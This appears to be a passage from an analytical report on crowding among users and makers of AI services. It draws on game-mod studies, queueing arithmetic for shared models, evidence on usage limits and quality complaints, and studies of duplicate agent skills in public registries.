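The 0.6% estimate is the least certain of these numbers. It differs from zero only at the 10% significance level, a looser standard than researchers usually accept, and the graduate figures were published only once a year, so they provided little variation to estimate from. But several other versions of the calculation also gave a negative effect. Having 10% more makers was associated with 2.6% fewer new mods for the more popular games and 0.8% fewer for the less popular ones.

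Boudreau and Jeppesen argue that makers, who weren't selling anything, were competing for attention rather than sales. One maker told them he watched visitor and download counts and that it was about "seeing your creation's name in lights". That reward grows with the audience but gets harder to win as more makers join. Other makers didn't care about attention. Minh Le, who created the mod *Counter-Strike*, said he made it to please himself and that it was a bonus if somebody else liked it. Makers like him would keep working however crowded the platform became.

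Players were still better off with more mod makers, since they played more as mods accumulated. But the larger choice of mods didn't lead to still more development. A company that spent money recruiting unpaid makers would get their mods, but it shouldn't have expected those mods to set off further growth.

Paid makers may also crowd each other. Boudreau and Jeppesen cite *Let a Thousand Flowers Bloom?* (2012), Boudreau's study of app developers, as evidence that competition can reduce paid makers' incentives. They expect network effects to last longer when makers are paid, perhaps until the number of entrants becomes extraordinarily high, because a larger market means more sales. Hobbyists, by contrast, have many reasons for working that are unrelated to audience size.

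They also mention that Atari's console platform did collapse in the 1980s, when so many companies were making games for it that the glut confused customers. On that account, Atari's trouble resembles Akerlof's used-car market more than a traffic jam, because customers couldn't tell which games were worth buying.

### When a fuller market matches less well

Large marketplaces can also make it harder for people to find each other. Netessine and Li (2020), in *Higher Market Thickness Reduces Matching Rate in Online Platforms*, studied a holiday home rental website that took in a batch of listings from other platforms in a single migration. Because this sudden growth wasn't a response to how well the site worked, they could treat it much like an experiment and separate the effect of size from the tendency of good platforms to grow. After allowing for other influences, they found that a thicker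 market, meaning one with more participants, had a lower matching rate.

A larger market is more likely to have a suitable home, but finding it takes more searching. A traveller may spend an evening comparing flats, ask about one that somebody else has just booked, and give up.

The number of matches can rise even as the matching rate falls. Suppose a site has 1,000 homes and 400 of them find a guest. If it grows to 2,000 homes and 600 find one, the rate has dropped from 40% to 30%, but 200 more homes are occupied. The owners of the original homes may well be worse off, while travellers as a group have gained. Owners would expect a lower matching rate whenever homes multiply faster than guests, because they have more competitors. But if travellers also succeed less often despite having more homes to choose from, the size of the market is making it harder for them to find a match.

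Dating sites have a similar problem, and some respond by limiting choice. *Competing by Restricting Choice* (Halaburda, Piskorski and Yildirim, 2016) compares a site that shows its members many candidates with one that shows only a few. More candidates give a member more choice, but those candidates have more choice too, so each is more likely to prefer someone else. In the model, people with poor prospects outside the site worry more about this competition and will pay more for the restrictive site, while people with good prospects prefer the unrestricted one. Competition within a group can therefore divide a market between platforms that can both survive.

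### What is scarce when copies are free

A song file can be copied without limit, but OpenNap users still had to wait because each copy came through another member's internet connection. A registry that distributes skills from its own servers has mostly removed this bottleneck, but a shared AI model still has a similar one. Its users add requests without adding chips, whereas a music sharer contributed at least a few songs and a connection. AI users do pay subscription fees, which the provider can spend on more chips. OpenNap's operators weren't running a business and had no such income.

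Attention is as scarce for skills as it was for game mods, and many skill makers are also unpaid. But a game can take months to make, while a skill can take an afternoon. Someone who expects nobody to notice his work may decide against making a game, which restrains crowding a little, but he may still publish a skill. If so, the number of skills could keep growing well past the point at which game makers would have lost interest, leaving less attention for each one. We can't tell from the estimates for games how far this would go.

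Matching depends on what is for sale. Only one family can rent a flat in a given week, so travellers have to find a flat and compete for it, while users of a skill only have to find it. AI agents that book flats or plumbers for people have to do both, so the findings from holiday rentals apply more directly to them than to a skill registry.

Extra copies of a skill may be free, but supporting the people who use them still takes time. Suppose a maker spends five hours a week answering questions about a skill. That is six minutes per user with 50 users, but less than four seconds with 5,000. The users compete for the maker's time even though none of them uses up the skill. A repair that helps everyone avoids much of this problem, but advice on one person's unusual set-up doesn't.

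The 2009 model applies least well because it assumes that everyone chooses a single platform. Makers can put the same skill in several registries, so a new registry doesn't have to pay them to leave an old one. This makes entry easier but may leave makers with less protection. In Belleflamme's account of markets where sellers can join several platforms and buyers use only one, platforms compete hard for buyers and ignore sellers' interests when setting prices. A registry in that position would have little reason to relieve crowding among its makers unless the crowding also hurt its users.

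## Do the users of a shared model slow or degrade it for each other?

Users of a shared AI model slow each other down when their requests come close to filling the provider's capacity. It is much less certain whether they also make its answers worse. Providers cap how much each subscriber can use, so some of the crowding never results in slow or bad answers.

### How requests share the chips

A model answers a request by first reading the whole prompt, including the earlier conversation and any attached files, and then writing the answer one token at a time. The first stage determines how long the user waits for the first word, and the second determines how fast the rest follows.

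To produce each token, chips have to fetch the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make it up) from memory. This takes about as long for one request as for many, so providers process requests in batches that share each fetch. With the simplest kind of batching, a two-line answer has to wait until the longest answer in its batch is finished. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) credits a system called Orca with introducing a more flexible method, which reconsiders the batch after every token. A finished answer can then leave at once, and a waiting request can take its place.

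Each request also needs its own memory to store intermediate results for the prompt and the answer so far, and longer text needs more of it. When the memory is full, new requests have to queue even if the processors have spare capacity. A single 200-page contract can take up space that would have held dozens of short questions.

Providers often keep these results for a while after an answer so that the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives. Anthropic deletes them after a period of inactivity to make room for other people's prompts, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Someone who comes back from lunch may wait longer for the next answer because other users needed the memory.

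### How delay grows with load

The simplest model of a queue gives the average time that a request takes, including both waiting and processing:

average time = 1 / (capacity − load)

Capacity and load are both in requests per second, and the time is in seconds. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that their lengths vary at random, and that the chips handle them one at a time. It leaves out retries, which can make a jam much worse. For a service that can handle 100 requests a second, it gives these results:

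| Load (requests per second) | Average time (seconds) | Delay that one more request causes the others, in total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |

At a load of 90 requests per second, the sender of one more request waits 0.1 seconds for it and adds a total of 0.9 seconds to other users' waits, which is a negative intra-group externality. Around that load, each extra request per second raises the average time by 0.01 seconds, and the increase applies to 90 requests every second. At a load of 99, one more request delays other users about 500 times as much as it would at 80.

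The delay depends on the gap between capacity and load, so the number of users doesn't determine it. If load doubles from 90 to 180 requests per second and capacity doubles from 100 to 200, the average time falls from 0.1 to 0.05 seconds. A provider that doubles its capacity by adding a second identical machine gets most of this benefit if the two machines share one queue. The average time is then about 0.053 seconds, because neither machine is idle while requests wait for the other. With separate queues, it stays at 0.1 seconds.

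Large providers can therefore run their chips closer to full capacity than small ones can. A service with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second still has an average response time of 0.1 seconds at a load of 990, while a service with a capacity of 100 must keep its load to 90 to match that time.

The formula treats capacity as fixed, but batching lets the chips produce more tokens a second when there are more requests to process together. Suppose that fetching the weights takes 20 milliseconds for each token and that every request in the batch adds 0.2 milliseconds. One person using the chips alone gets about 50 tokens a second. With 100 people in the batch, each gets 25, but the chips produce 2,500 in total. The hundredth person slows the others by only about half a percent, and sharing the chips among all 100 makes each token much cheaper to produce.

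This mild slowdown lasts until the memory is full. If the memory holds 100 requests, the 101st has to wait for another answer to finish, and from then on the delays behave more like those in the table. A service can therefore seem barely crowded at most levels of demand and then become very slow after a small increase in load.

The number of requests is also a poor measure of load when their sizes differ so much. A very long prompt can occupy the processors and interrupt text generation for everyone else in the batch. Li and colleagues mention that DistServe avoids this by using separate resources to process prompts and generate text.

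### Measured delays

Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, sent identical questions to eight models once an hour for five days in July 2025, with answers of up to 512 tokens. Llama-3.1-405B, accessed through the hosting company Together AI, took between 6.5 and 450 seconds. Those extremes are single calls out of about 120, so a typical user would have seen much less variation. The standard deviation of the response time was 4% of the average for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 37% for GPT-4o and 135% for the smaller Llama-3.1-70B. All of these models are now old. On one of the days, the 405B model answered faster than the 70B one, although it needs several times as much computation per token.

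Bian and colleagues suggest that requests may have been queueing for scarce chips, but they couldn't see inside the data centres and also mention ordinary fluctuations in cloud computing as a possible cause. A second test suggests that requests slow each other. In September 2025, OpenAI had just begun to offer faster processing at a higher price, and this option cut GPT-4o's average time from 9.39 seconds to 5.08. Nearly half of the ordinary time was therefore avoidable with the same model. Waiting behind other requests, or sharing a large batch with them, would explain the difference, though OpenAI might also run the higher-priced requests on faster hardware.

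Li and colleagues had better data on demand. Their records came from AI Ping, a Chinese service that passes customers' requests to companies hosting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the last quarter of 2025, requests were lowest between 6 and 8 in the morning, Beijing time, and peaked between 3 and 4 in the afternoon. Between 9 and 11 in the evening, the number of users rose again, but requests did not rise in proportion. Weekday traffic was more concentrated than weekend traffic. Li and colleagues infer that automated jobs cause much of the weekday peak.

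A provider that wants to avoid delays has to own enough chips for mid-afternoon demand, and many of them will be mostly idle at dawn. But the study doesn't show that busier hosts were slower. Some hosts handled more than a million calls and responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of them, while others with less traffic responded slowly to almost 5%. This fits the idea that crowding depends on load relative to capacity, although a badly run host can also be slow for reasons unrelated to its other users.

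Hosts mostly charged close to the official price for popular models, though their speeds varied widely. When AI Ping chose a host for each request to DeepSeek-V3.2, the average writing speed was about 90% higher than when requests went straight to the model's official service. Twenty-three of the 29 companies in the sample offered the original DeepSeek-V3 and R1 models, so a customer who found one host crowded had many others to try, far more than someone who wants GPT or Claude has.

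Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe that hosts differ. They also don't disclose the threshold for counting a response as slow. The range between hosts is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Do answers get worse at busy times?

A provider that is short of chips could keep its answers fast by lowering their quality. It could shorten prompts, send requests to a compressed version of the model whose weights are stored less precisely, or let the model choose from fewer words. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) list these methods in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* as possible reasons a model might do worse at some hours than at others, then look for such a pattern in GPT-4o.

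From 5 August to 31 October 2025, Tschisgale and Wulff gave GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours, always using the same model version, settings and instructions. The problem, from the German Physics Olympiad, offers four statements about how long two batteries can power two bulbs, only one of which is true. The model scored a quarter of a point for each statement it judged correctly. They chose a problem that was moderately difficult for GPT-4o, so that its score could rise or fall. Over 6,930 attempts, the score averaged 0.63 out of 1, with no upward or downward trend.

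They averaged each set of ten scores, then looked for cycles in the averages using Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of measurements into regular waves. If the model's daily rhythm differs between weekdays and weekends, the averages should contain a weekly wave and two others of about 21 and 28 hours. They found waves of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours, which together accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the averages. The score changed by 0.139 between the highest and lowest points of the combined pattern.

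A swing of that size would matter to anyone who relies on the model, and two or three of the waves are close to where Tschisgale and Wulff predicted. But much of the pattern may be chance. They found six significant waves, and noise alone would yield four or five on average, because the analysis tested nearly 90 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of a false positive.

The overall scatter raises the same doubt. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten would have a standard deviation of about 0.082 even if the model never changed. The figures reported for the six waves imply that the averages had a standard deviation of about 0.083. Chance could therefore explain nearly all of the scatter, though there could still be a small real rhythm.

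Even a real rhythm wouldn't show that users were degrading the model for each other. The study covers one model and one problem. Tschisgale and Wulff had no data on OpenAI's load, and they say their results don't establish a cause. They propose running the same test on models from other providers and on a locally hosted model with no other users. If load causes the rhythm, it should weaken or disappear on the local model.

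### What Anthropic says about quality

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. In an incident report at the time, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic blamed bugs and denied that it ever intentionally lowers quality because of demand. In a fuller explanation on 17 September, quoted by Willison (2025), it said that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Anthropic had by then found three bugs, and InfoQ (2025) reports that heavy load caused none of them.

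Anthropic's statement doesn't contradict Tschisgale and Wulff, who tested a different company's model. Outsiders can't easily check what a company says about itself, but Anthropic gave a specific alternative explanation, and the complaints largely concerned a few weeks rather than particular hours of the day.

Growth may still have contributed to the bugs. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and InfoQ reports that commentators pointed to the difficulty of this. A company that needs more capacity than one supplier can provide may have to accept this complexity, which gives its systems more ways to fail. In that case, growth would accidentally harm quality at any hour of the day.

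In April 2026, Anthropic explained another decline, which affected its programming agent Claude Code and two related products but not the API. It traced the complaints to three changes.

The first change deliberately traded quality for speed. Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of thinking from high to medium. In its tests, medium had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, saying it had been the wrong trade-off.

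Anthropic attributed these waits to long thinking, not to other users' requests. The case shows that a provider can make its product worse without changing the underlying model, and Anthropic repeated in the same document that it never intentionally degrades its models. Scarcity can also affect quality indirectly. Medium effort let subscribers do more before they reached their usage limits, and where computing time is rationed, both users and providers have a reason to prefer less thinking.

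The second change was meant to save time when someone returned to a conversation after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to drop the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every later step, so Claude kept losing the reasons for its earlier decisions. The chips also had to reprocess more of each conversation, which Anthropic believes used up some people's limits too fast. The third change was an instruction to write less. It lowered results by 3% on one of Anthropic's tests, and the company withdrew it after four days.

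### Limits instead of delays

A provider can also prevent delays by refusing requests from users who have reached a usage limit. Suppose a service with a capacity of 100 requests a second receives 99. If it accepts them all, the average response time is 1 second. If it refuses nine, the other 90 take an average of 0.1 seconds each. Response times for the accepted requests wouldn't show that the service was crowded, but the users it refused would be waiting for their allowance to renew. Studies of response times therefore understate crowding wherever providers use such limits.

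Cohen (2026), an OpenAI engineer, writes in *Beyond rate limits* that the company's rate limits smooth demand and keep access fair. According to Cohen, if OpenAI simply raised the limits for Codex, its programming agent, and Sora, its video generator, it would run out of capacity to serve everyone. The company instead let people buy credits once they reached a limit.

In August 2025, Anthropic added weekly usage limits to the existing ones that renewed every five hours. It told customers by email that some people were sharing or reselling their accounts and others were running Claude around the clock, and that this was "impacting system capacity for all" (email posted in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, thebestmoshe, 2025). It expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. One customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, according to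 a company statement quoted by Willison (2025).

Programs greatly increase this kind of inequality. A person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while automated work has no such natural limit (Axios, *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*, 2026). In May 2026, Anthropic gave subscribers a separate monthly credit for using Claude through outside agent software such as OpenClaw. Some customers responded that they were leaving for Codex, and OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of it.

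The clearest evidence of scarcity comes from limits that depend on the time of day. Anthropic doubled five-hour allowances from 13 to 28 March 2026, except between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays (*Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). That month, it also made allowances run out faster during those hours. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports an employee's estimate that 7% of users would reach limits they wouldn't have reached before. The change mostly affected people on the cheaper Pro plan. On the largest plan, only about 2% would notice a real difference.

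The queue formula shows why moving requests to quieter hours helps so much. Suppose the service with a capacity of 100 requests a second receives 99 a second by day and 50 at night. If nine requests a second move from day to night, the average time falls from 1 second to 0.1 by day and rises from 0.02 seconds to 0.024 at night.

Anthropic dropped the peak-hour restriction for Claude Code in May, when it obtained more chips. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would have access to more than 220,000 additional Nvidia processors within the month. The same day, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for paying Claude Code users and raised the API limits for its Opus models. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) says the company had been struggling to meet developers' needs. This is how an overcrowded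 service should respond to new capacity, although users received larger allowances instead of faster answers.

Later changes are harder to interpret. Anthropic temporarily raised weekly limits by 50% (*Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026), and a permanent 25% increase was due to replace this on 14 September. Reece (2026), a software developer, complained that he had to read the announcement several times before he saw that it was bad news. Subscribers would have 17% less weekly allowance than in the summer, but still more than in April.

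OpenAI temporarily removed the five-hour limit on Codex for Plus, Pro and Business users in July, according to a forum post by Smith (2026). It also gives out resets, which restore a used-up allowance to 100%, either immediately or when the user chooses. OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex* describes the free ones as discretionary promotions that don't permanently raise limits.

Limits that follow the daily peak, or that change when new chips arrive, are better evidence of crowding than the size of an allowance in any one week. A generous reset may mean that OpenAI has chips to spare, or that it wants to win customers from Anthropic. Anthropic reset everybody's limits in April to make up for the problems with Claude Code. Reaching a limit early doesn't always indicate scarcity either, since OpenAI once found a fault that made Codex count usage too fast.

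### When more users improve the service

New users can also make a shared model better for existing ones. They help fill batches, which lowers the cost of each answer, and they report faults. Anthropic said user feedback ultimately let it find and fix the problems of early 2026. Providers also learn to run a model more efficiently. For several models, Li and colleagues found the first word arrived sooner at the end of the quarter than in the week after launch, while the writing speed held steady or improved. They think hosts had tuned their systems since then. A comparison of two weeks can't rule out other reasons, such as shorter prompts.

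The most important benefit new users bring is probably money, which new members didn't bring to the OpenNap music networks. Anthropic's revenue was $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times what it was a year earlier. Most of it came from charges for the tokens customers used and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), based on the company's filing for its planned stock-market listing.

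The same request can help or harm other users, depending on how its sender pays. A business that pays by the token and a subscriber on a flat fee both add to the load, but only the business's request brings in more money for new chips.

Turning revenue into computing capacity takes time. The SpaceX chips were due within a month, but Anthropic's much larger supply from Google and Broadcom wouldn't begin to arrive until 2027. In the meantime, the company rented computing on short-term contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the cost of these contracts at $5 billion for the third quarter, about 30% of revenue. They turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that growth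 was slowing at the same time.

Anthropic also needs chips to train new models, so some of the $5 billion may not have gone towards relieving crowding among its users. To the extent that it did, the crowding raised the company's costs instead of slowing its responses. Without the short-term contracts, subscribers would probably have had tighter limits until the cheaper long-term capacity arrived.

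## Do makers of skills and plugins crowd each other out?

Makers of AI skills probably crowd each other out, because they compete for users' attention and many publish nearly the same thing. But nobody seems to have measured how much an additional maker hurts the others. The most striking figures, on the number of skills and the share of duplicates, aren't enough to determine this.

### How many skills there are

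*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,014,000 public skills in spring 2026, compared with about 37,000 in January. The busiest day was 7 April, with 33,692 additions. SkillsMP alone listed 1,640,440 skills on 6 June, according to *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026), and had passed 4 million by November.

The April peak is less certain than it looks because Li and colleagues dated each skill by the last change to its repository (a project's folder on GitHub). If someone corrected a typo in April in a repository of 5,000 old skills, all 5,000 could count as new.

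The totals also overstate how many different skills users can choose from. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Skill Market*, collected 13,564 programming skills from four marketplaces and found that the repositories of 2,067 of them, about 15%, no longer existed. The SkillsBench count also includes some skills twice, because it removed duplicates within each type of source but not between types. These duplicates can't inflate the total much, since marketplaces supplied 1,773,213 of the 2,014,000 skills.

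A bigger problem is that a popular skill can make the catalogue look more crowded without facing any new rivals, because some listings are just copies made when people install it. SkillsMP indexes skill files in public repositories, whether or not anyone meant to publish them. An agent installs a skill by copying its folder, often into the project it is working on. If that project is public, the copy can become another listing. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, examined 23,199 skills in ordinary software projects and traced 3,709 of them to skills.sh, a registry that doesn't collect files in this way. About 70% of those 3,709 were nearly word-for-word copies.

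### How many are duplicates

Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in *Agent Skills*, studied all 40,285 skills that skills.sh listed on 5 February 2026. They converted the names to lower case and removed special characters, so "Code-Review" and "codereview" would match, and found that 46.3% of listings shared a name with at least one other. Most groups of matching names were small, but a few names appeared more than 100 times, which suggests that people were reposting skills or generating them from templates.

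Names are a rough guide to which skills are duplicates. Two people can independently write quite different skills called "code-review", and a search for matching names would miss a copy called "pull-request-helper". Gao and colleagues checked 30 pairs of skills with the same name but very little text in common, and all 30 were independent work. Ling and colleagues also tried comparing the meaning of names and descriptions, but many descriptions were too short or formulaic to separate real duplicates from loosely related skills.

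Other researchers compared the files themselves. In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognise modified copies from their descriptions, instructions and code. *SkillCenter* (2026) used a simpler measure, text overlap.

| Study | Skills compared | What counts as a duplicate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | 40,285 | Same name, ignoring case and special characters | 46.3% |
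| Zhu and colleagues | 137,470 | Similar to another skill, according to the detector | 66.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 137,470 | Identical file | 14.6% |
| *SkillCenter* | About 217,000 | At least 80% overlap in five-word sequences | 11.5% |
| *Skills Are Not Islands* | 1,434,046 | Identical file | 0.5% |

The two figures for identical files differ almost thirtyfold, so the result depends on which skills a study collects as well as how it defines a duplicate. In *SkillCenter*, the share was only about 5% on ClawHub, where makers upload their own work, while most of the redundancy was in files gathered from GitHub.

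Zhu and colleagues also estimated that their 137,470 skills represent only 56,043 distinct ones, a ratio of 2.45 to 1. This probably overstates the duplication. Their method puts skills A and C in the same group if both resemble B, even if they don't resemble each other, and one group grew to 61,651 skills. It's hard to believe that 45% of all the skills are versions of a single skill. Without that group, the ratio falls to about 1.35. The researchers warn that the ratio is sensitive to how strict the detector is.

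Whether users would accept either skill matters more to makers than whether a rival copied them. Two people who independently write good invoice skills compete as directly as a maker and a rival who copied them.

### When another version helps

A second version of a skill can be worth having. Ling and colleagues cite examples such as stronger safety checks, support for more tools and clearer documentation. Gao and colleagues found one case in which someone had adapted an Android skill to use the same software library as the rest of the project. A copy can also remain available after the original's maker deletes it.

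If the copies differ only in wording, they give users more to read without giving them more choice. Suppose 300 people have installed an invoice skill. With one listing, a newcomer sees all 300 installs and every comment. With ten near-identical listings, the newcomer sees about 30 installs on each, and a fault reported on one listing doesn't appear on the other nine.

Copies also go out of date. Gao and colleagues found 1,295 copied skills that nobody had edited since adding them to a project. For 40% of these, the original had since changed.

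A registry could help by pointing users to the best version of a skill, but the best version is hard to identify. Zhu and colleagues looked at groups of three or more skills with similar names. They called a skill superseded if another in its group did at least as well on length, number of code blocks, and amount of explanation in ordinary language, and better on one of them. By that standard, 67% of the skills in these groups were superseded.

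More complete skills don't necessarily work better, though. Li and colleagues had AI agents attempt 87 tasks with and without skills chosen by experts. Standard-length skills raised the success rate by 21.5 percentage points, while the most comprehensive ones raised it by only 0.7. The tasks also differed, so length may not fully explain the gap. Still, a short skill may be a better choice than the longer one that "superseded" it.

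### Unequal attention

Some categories on skills.sh look crowded. Ling and colleagues found that 567 web search skills averaged 1,268 installs each, while 9,664 software infrastructure skills averaged 114. They suggest that programming skills are easy to write, so installs spread over many close substitutes.

The other categories fit this pattern less well. The 255 skills for managing files on a user's computer averaged only 42 installs, and the 5,743 skills for writing code averaged 235. Categories differ in demand and in how hard their skills are to make. A web search skill needs regular repairs as outside services change, which probably discourages rivals and makes a reliable one more valuable.

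Output is also uneven. Ten of the 14,873 authors in the study by Zhu and colleagues produced 24.7% of the skills, partly because some accounts collect and republish other people's work. OpenAI's GPT Store, a catalogue of customised versions of ChatGPT called GPTs, was similar. According to *GPTs Window Shopping* (2024), ten of the store's 131,000 authors had each published more than 1,000.

None of this shows that makers are taking users from each other. On ClawHub, the top tenth of skills get almost half the downloads. The download figures would look the same whether the other skills are losing users to the top tenth or hardly anyone wants those other skills.

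### What makers get paid

Makers on a free registry earn nothing from a download, so crowding can't reduce their direct income. OpenAI, by contrast, announced in *Introducing the GPT Store* in January 2024 that it would pay builders in the United States according to how much people used their GPTs. Analytics India Magazine later reported that the company was testing such payments with a small group. Figures on builders' earnings could show whether pay per builder fell as rivals arrived, but public ones are hard to find.

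In a 5% sample of the GPT store, the creation of new GPTs slowed after 19 January 2024. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) suggests that the market was saturated or that makers saw little chance of being paid, but doesn't test either explanation. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (2024) followed two outside catalogues of GPTs and found that growth levelled off after May. Only a quarter of the GPTs received updates. Makers may have felt crowded out, but they could also have lost interest once the novelty wore off.

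Many skill makers have other reasons to publish. Companies such as Stripe and Cloudflare offer skills that teach agents to use their services, as *@skills* (2026) describes. If somebody republishes Stripe's skill, the company loses a download but may gain a customer. A hobbyist who hoped to become known for a payment skill loses the download without gaining a customer. The own-group effect *b* may therefore be clearly negative for the hobbyist and close to zero, or even positive, for Stripe.

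### Whether rivalry makes makers work harder

Crowding can sometimes increase effort. A maker with no rivals has little reason to improve a skill, and a first competitor may give them a reason to. *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities* (2026) notes that when rewards depend on relative standing, more competition can drive out some contributors and make others work harder.

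The economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 model of contests shows how both can happen. Suppose the makers of invoice skills compete for an audience worth $100 a month to them in total, and each maker's share of the audience equals their share of the total effort. With n identical makers, each puts in effort worth 100(n − 1)/n² dollars and has 100/n² dollars left after subtracting that amount.

| Makers | Effort by each | Total effort | Left for each |
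|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| 2 | $25 | $50 | $25 |
| 5 | $16 | $80 | $4 |
| 10 | $9 | $90 | $1 |

A second maker considerably harms the first but also gives it a reason to put in effort. Each additional maker reduces the effort of each of the others, though total effort keeps rising. With ten makers, their combined effort uses up almost all the value of the audience they are competing for.

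Users benefit if that effort improves the skills. But a maker can also compete by publishing the same skill under ten names, which takes attention from rivals without giving users anything new. Copying takes so little work that this may often be the easier way to gain a larger share.

Data on maintenance are only loosely consistent with the idea that competition discourages makers. Cao and colleagues found that most of the ClawHub programming skills they examined never got beyond their first version. Gao and colleagues found that 61% of the skills people had written for their own projects changed at least once within a year. People may take better care of skills they use themselves, regardless of how many rivals there are. The comparison is also rough, because a small edit to a project file takes less work than a new release, and some of the ClawHub skills were only a few months old. Some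 skills may also be short text files that need no further changes.

### Simulated markets

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a market in which AI agents do freelance work. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or gives up the chance of income to train in one type of work. The platform favours low prices and good reputations, and it limits how many jobs an agent can take at once.

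When agents could take many jobs at once, those with the best reputations got a disproportionate share. Having more types of work made the market more equal. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and close to 1 when one agent gets everything. In a test with 100 agents that acted at random, it was 0.70 with one type of work and 0.24 with 64 types. Skills are an extreme case, since nothing prevents the best-known invoice skill from serving everybody who needs one. But its maker has no particular advantage in translating recipes.

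The market's rules also affected how much agents invested in training. When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut each other and trained less. They trained more when their pay depended on the quality of their work than when they received a flat fee. In a contest among eight language models and two simple programs, the model with the largest market share spent 2.9% of its rounds training. It won 93% of its bids, at prices averaging 55% of the clients' budgets.

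Download counts on a free registry resemble a flat fee, because each download counts the same whether the skill was made carefully or carelessly. But Chiu and colleagues kept the number of agents constant when they changed the payment rules, so their results don't show the effect of adding a competitor.

In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026), ten simulated users chose among six language models to answer factual questions and gradually came to prefer those that had given them correct answers. A seventh model joined halfway through.

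| Model | Share before Qwen3 joined | Share after | Share before DeepSeek joined | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | – | 36.0% | 51.6% | 57.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29.4% | 29.4% | 14.8% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.0% | 11.6% | – | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 14.4% | 5.6% | 10.6% | 4.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.8% | 4.4% | 9.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 12.8% | 6.4% | 7.4% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 8.6% | 6.6% | 6.0% | 3.2% |

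In both runs, the weaker models accounted for most of the lost market share, and the market became more concentrated. If skill registries worked the same way, a good new skill would hurt the least popular skills and barely affect the most popular one.

But the newcomer may not have caused all of these losses. Qwen3's share rose after DeepSeek joined, which suggests users were still discovering how good Qwen3 was. The weaker models would probably have lost users to it anyway. A matching run without the newcomer would have separated the two effects. The number of questions was fixed, so any the newcomer gained had to come from the other models. In a real registry, a good new skill might attract people who would otherwise have installed nothing.

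### What it would take to find out

In real registries, makers and users often arrive together, which can hide crowding. Between 16 January and 5 February 2026, the number of skills on skills.sh rose from 2,179 to 40,285, with 8,857 appearing on 25 January alone. The next day, more than 25,000 people starred OpenClaw on GitHub, its highest daily total. Ling and colleagues think the same publicity drove both. Installs per skill could have risen during those weeks even if every new maker was taking users from the others.

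*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with language model developers, where competition and the models change together. Boudreau and Jeppesen used outside events to avoid this problem for game mods, but there seems to be no comparable study of skill or GPT makers.

A registry could run the experiment itself, because it controls what users see. Suppose it hides a new invoice skill from a random half of its users for a month. The ten existing invoice skills get 1,000 installs from the users who can't see the new one and 940 from those who can, while the new skill gets 200. The new skill has taken 60 of those installs from its rivals, and the other 140 add to the total for invoice skills.

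This would miss any users who came to the registry because of the new skill. A month would also be too short to learn whether the ten other makers responded by improving their skills, publishing more copies or giving up.

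## Does a larger choice of tools make an assistant worse at choosing?

After a user installs a skill, the assistant still has to pick it out from the others whenever it is needed. Experiments in 2026 found that assistants usually get worse at this as the number of skills grows, especially if several are alike. Makers can therefore crowd each other inside a single user's assistant, as well as in search results. However, a public registry can grow without adding any skills to that user's assistant.

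### How an assistant picks a skill

According to *The Router Within* (2026), the model in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex chooses from a list of the names and descriptions of all installed skills. For example, a model asked to turn a folder of French invoices into a spreadsheet in dollars might have an invoice reader and a currency converter on its list.

The model may open the wrong skill, open only one of the two it needs, or start work without opening any. It has to choose before it sees the full instructions, so it can miss a good skill that has a vague description.

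A long list also takes more computing time to process. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) found in *Lost in Implicit Routing* that adding 1,000 irrelevant skills raised a model's input per task from 485,000 tokens to 1.95 million. The list is about 36,000 tokens long, so the model must have processed it about 40 times during each task.

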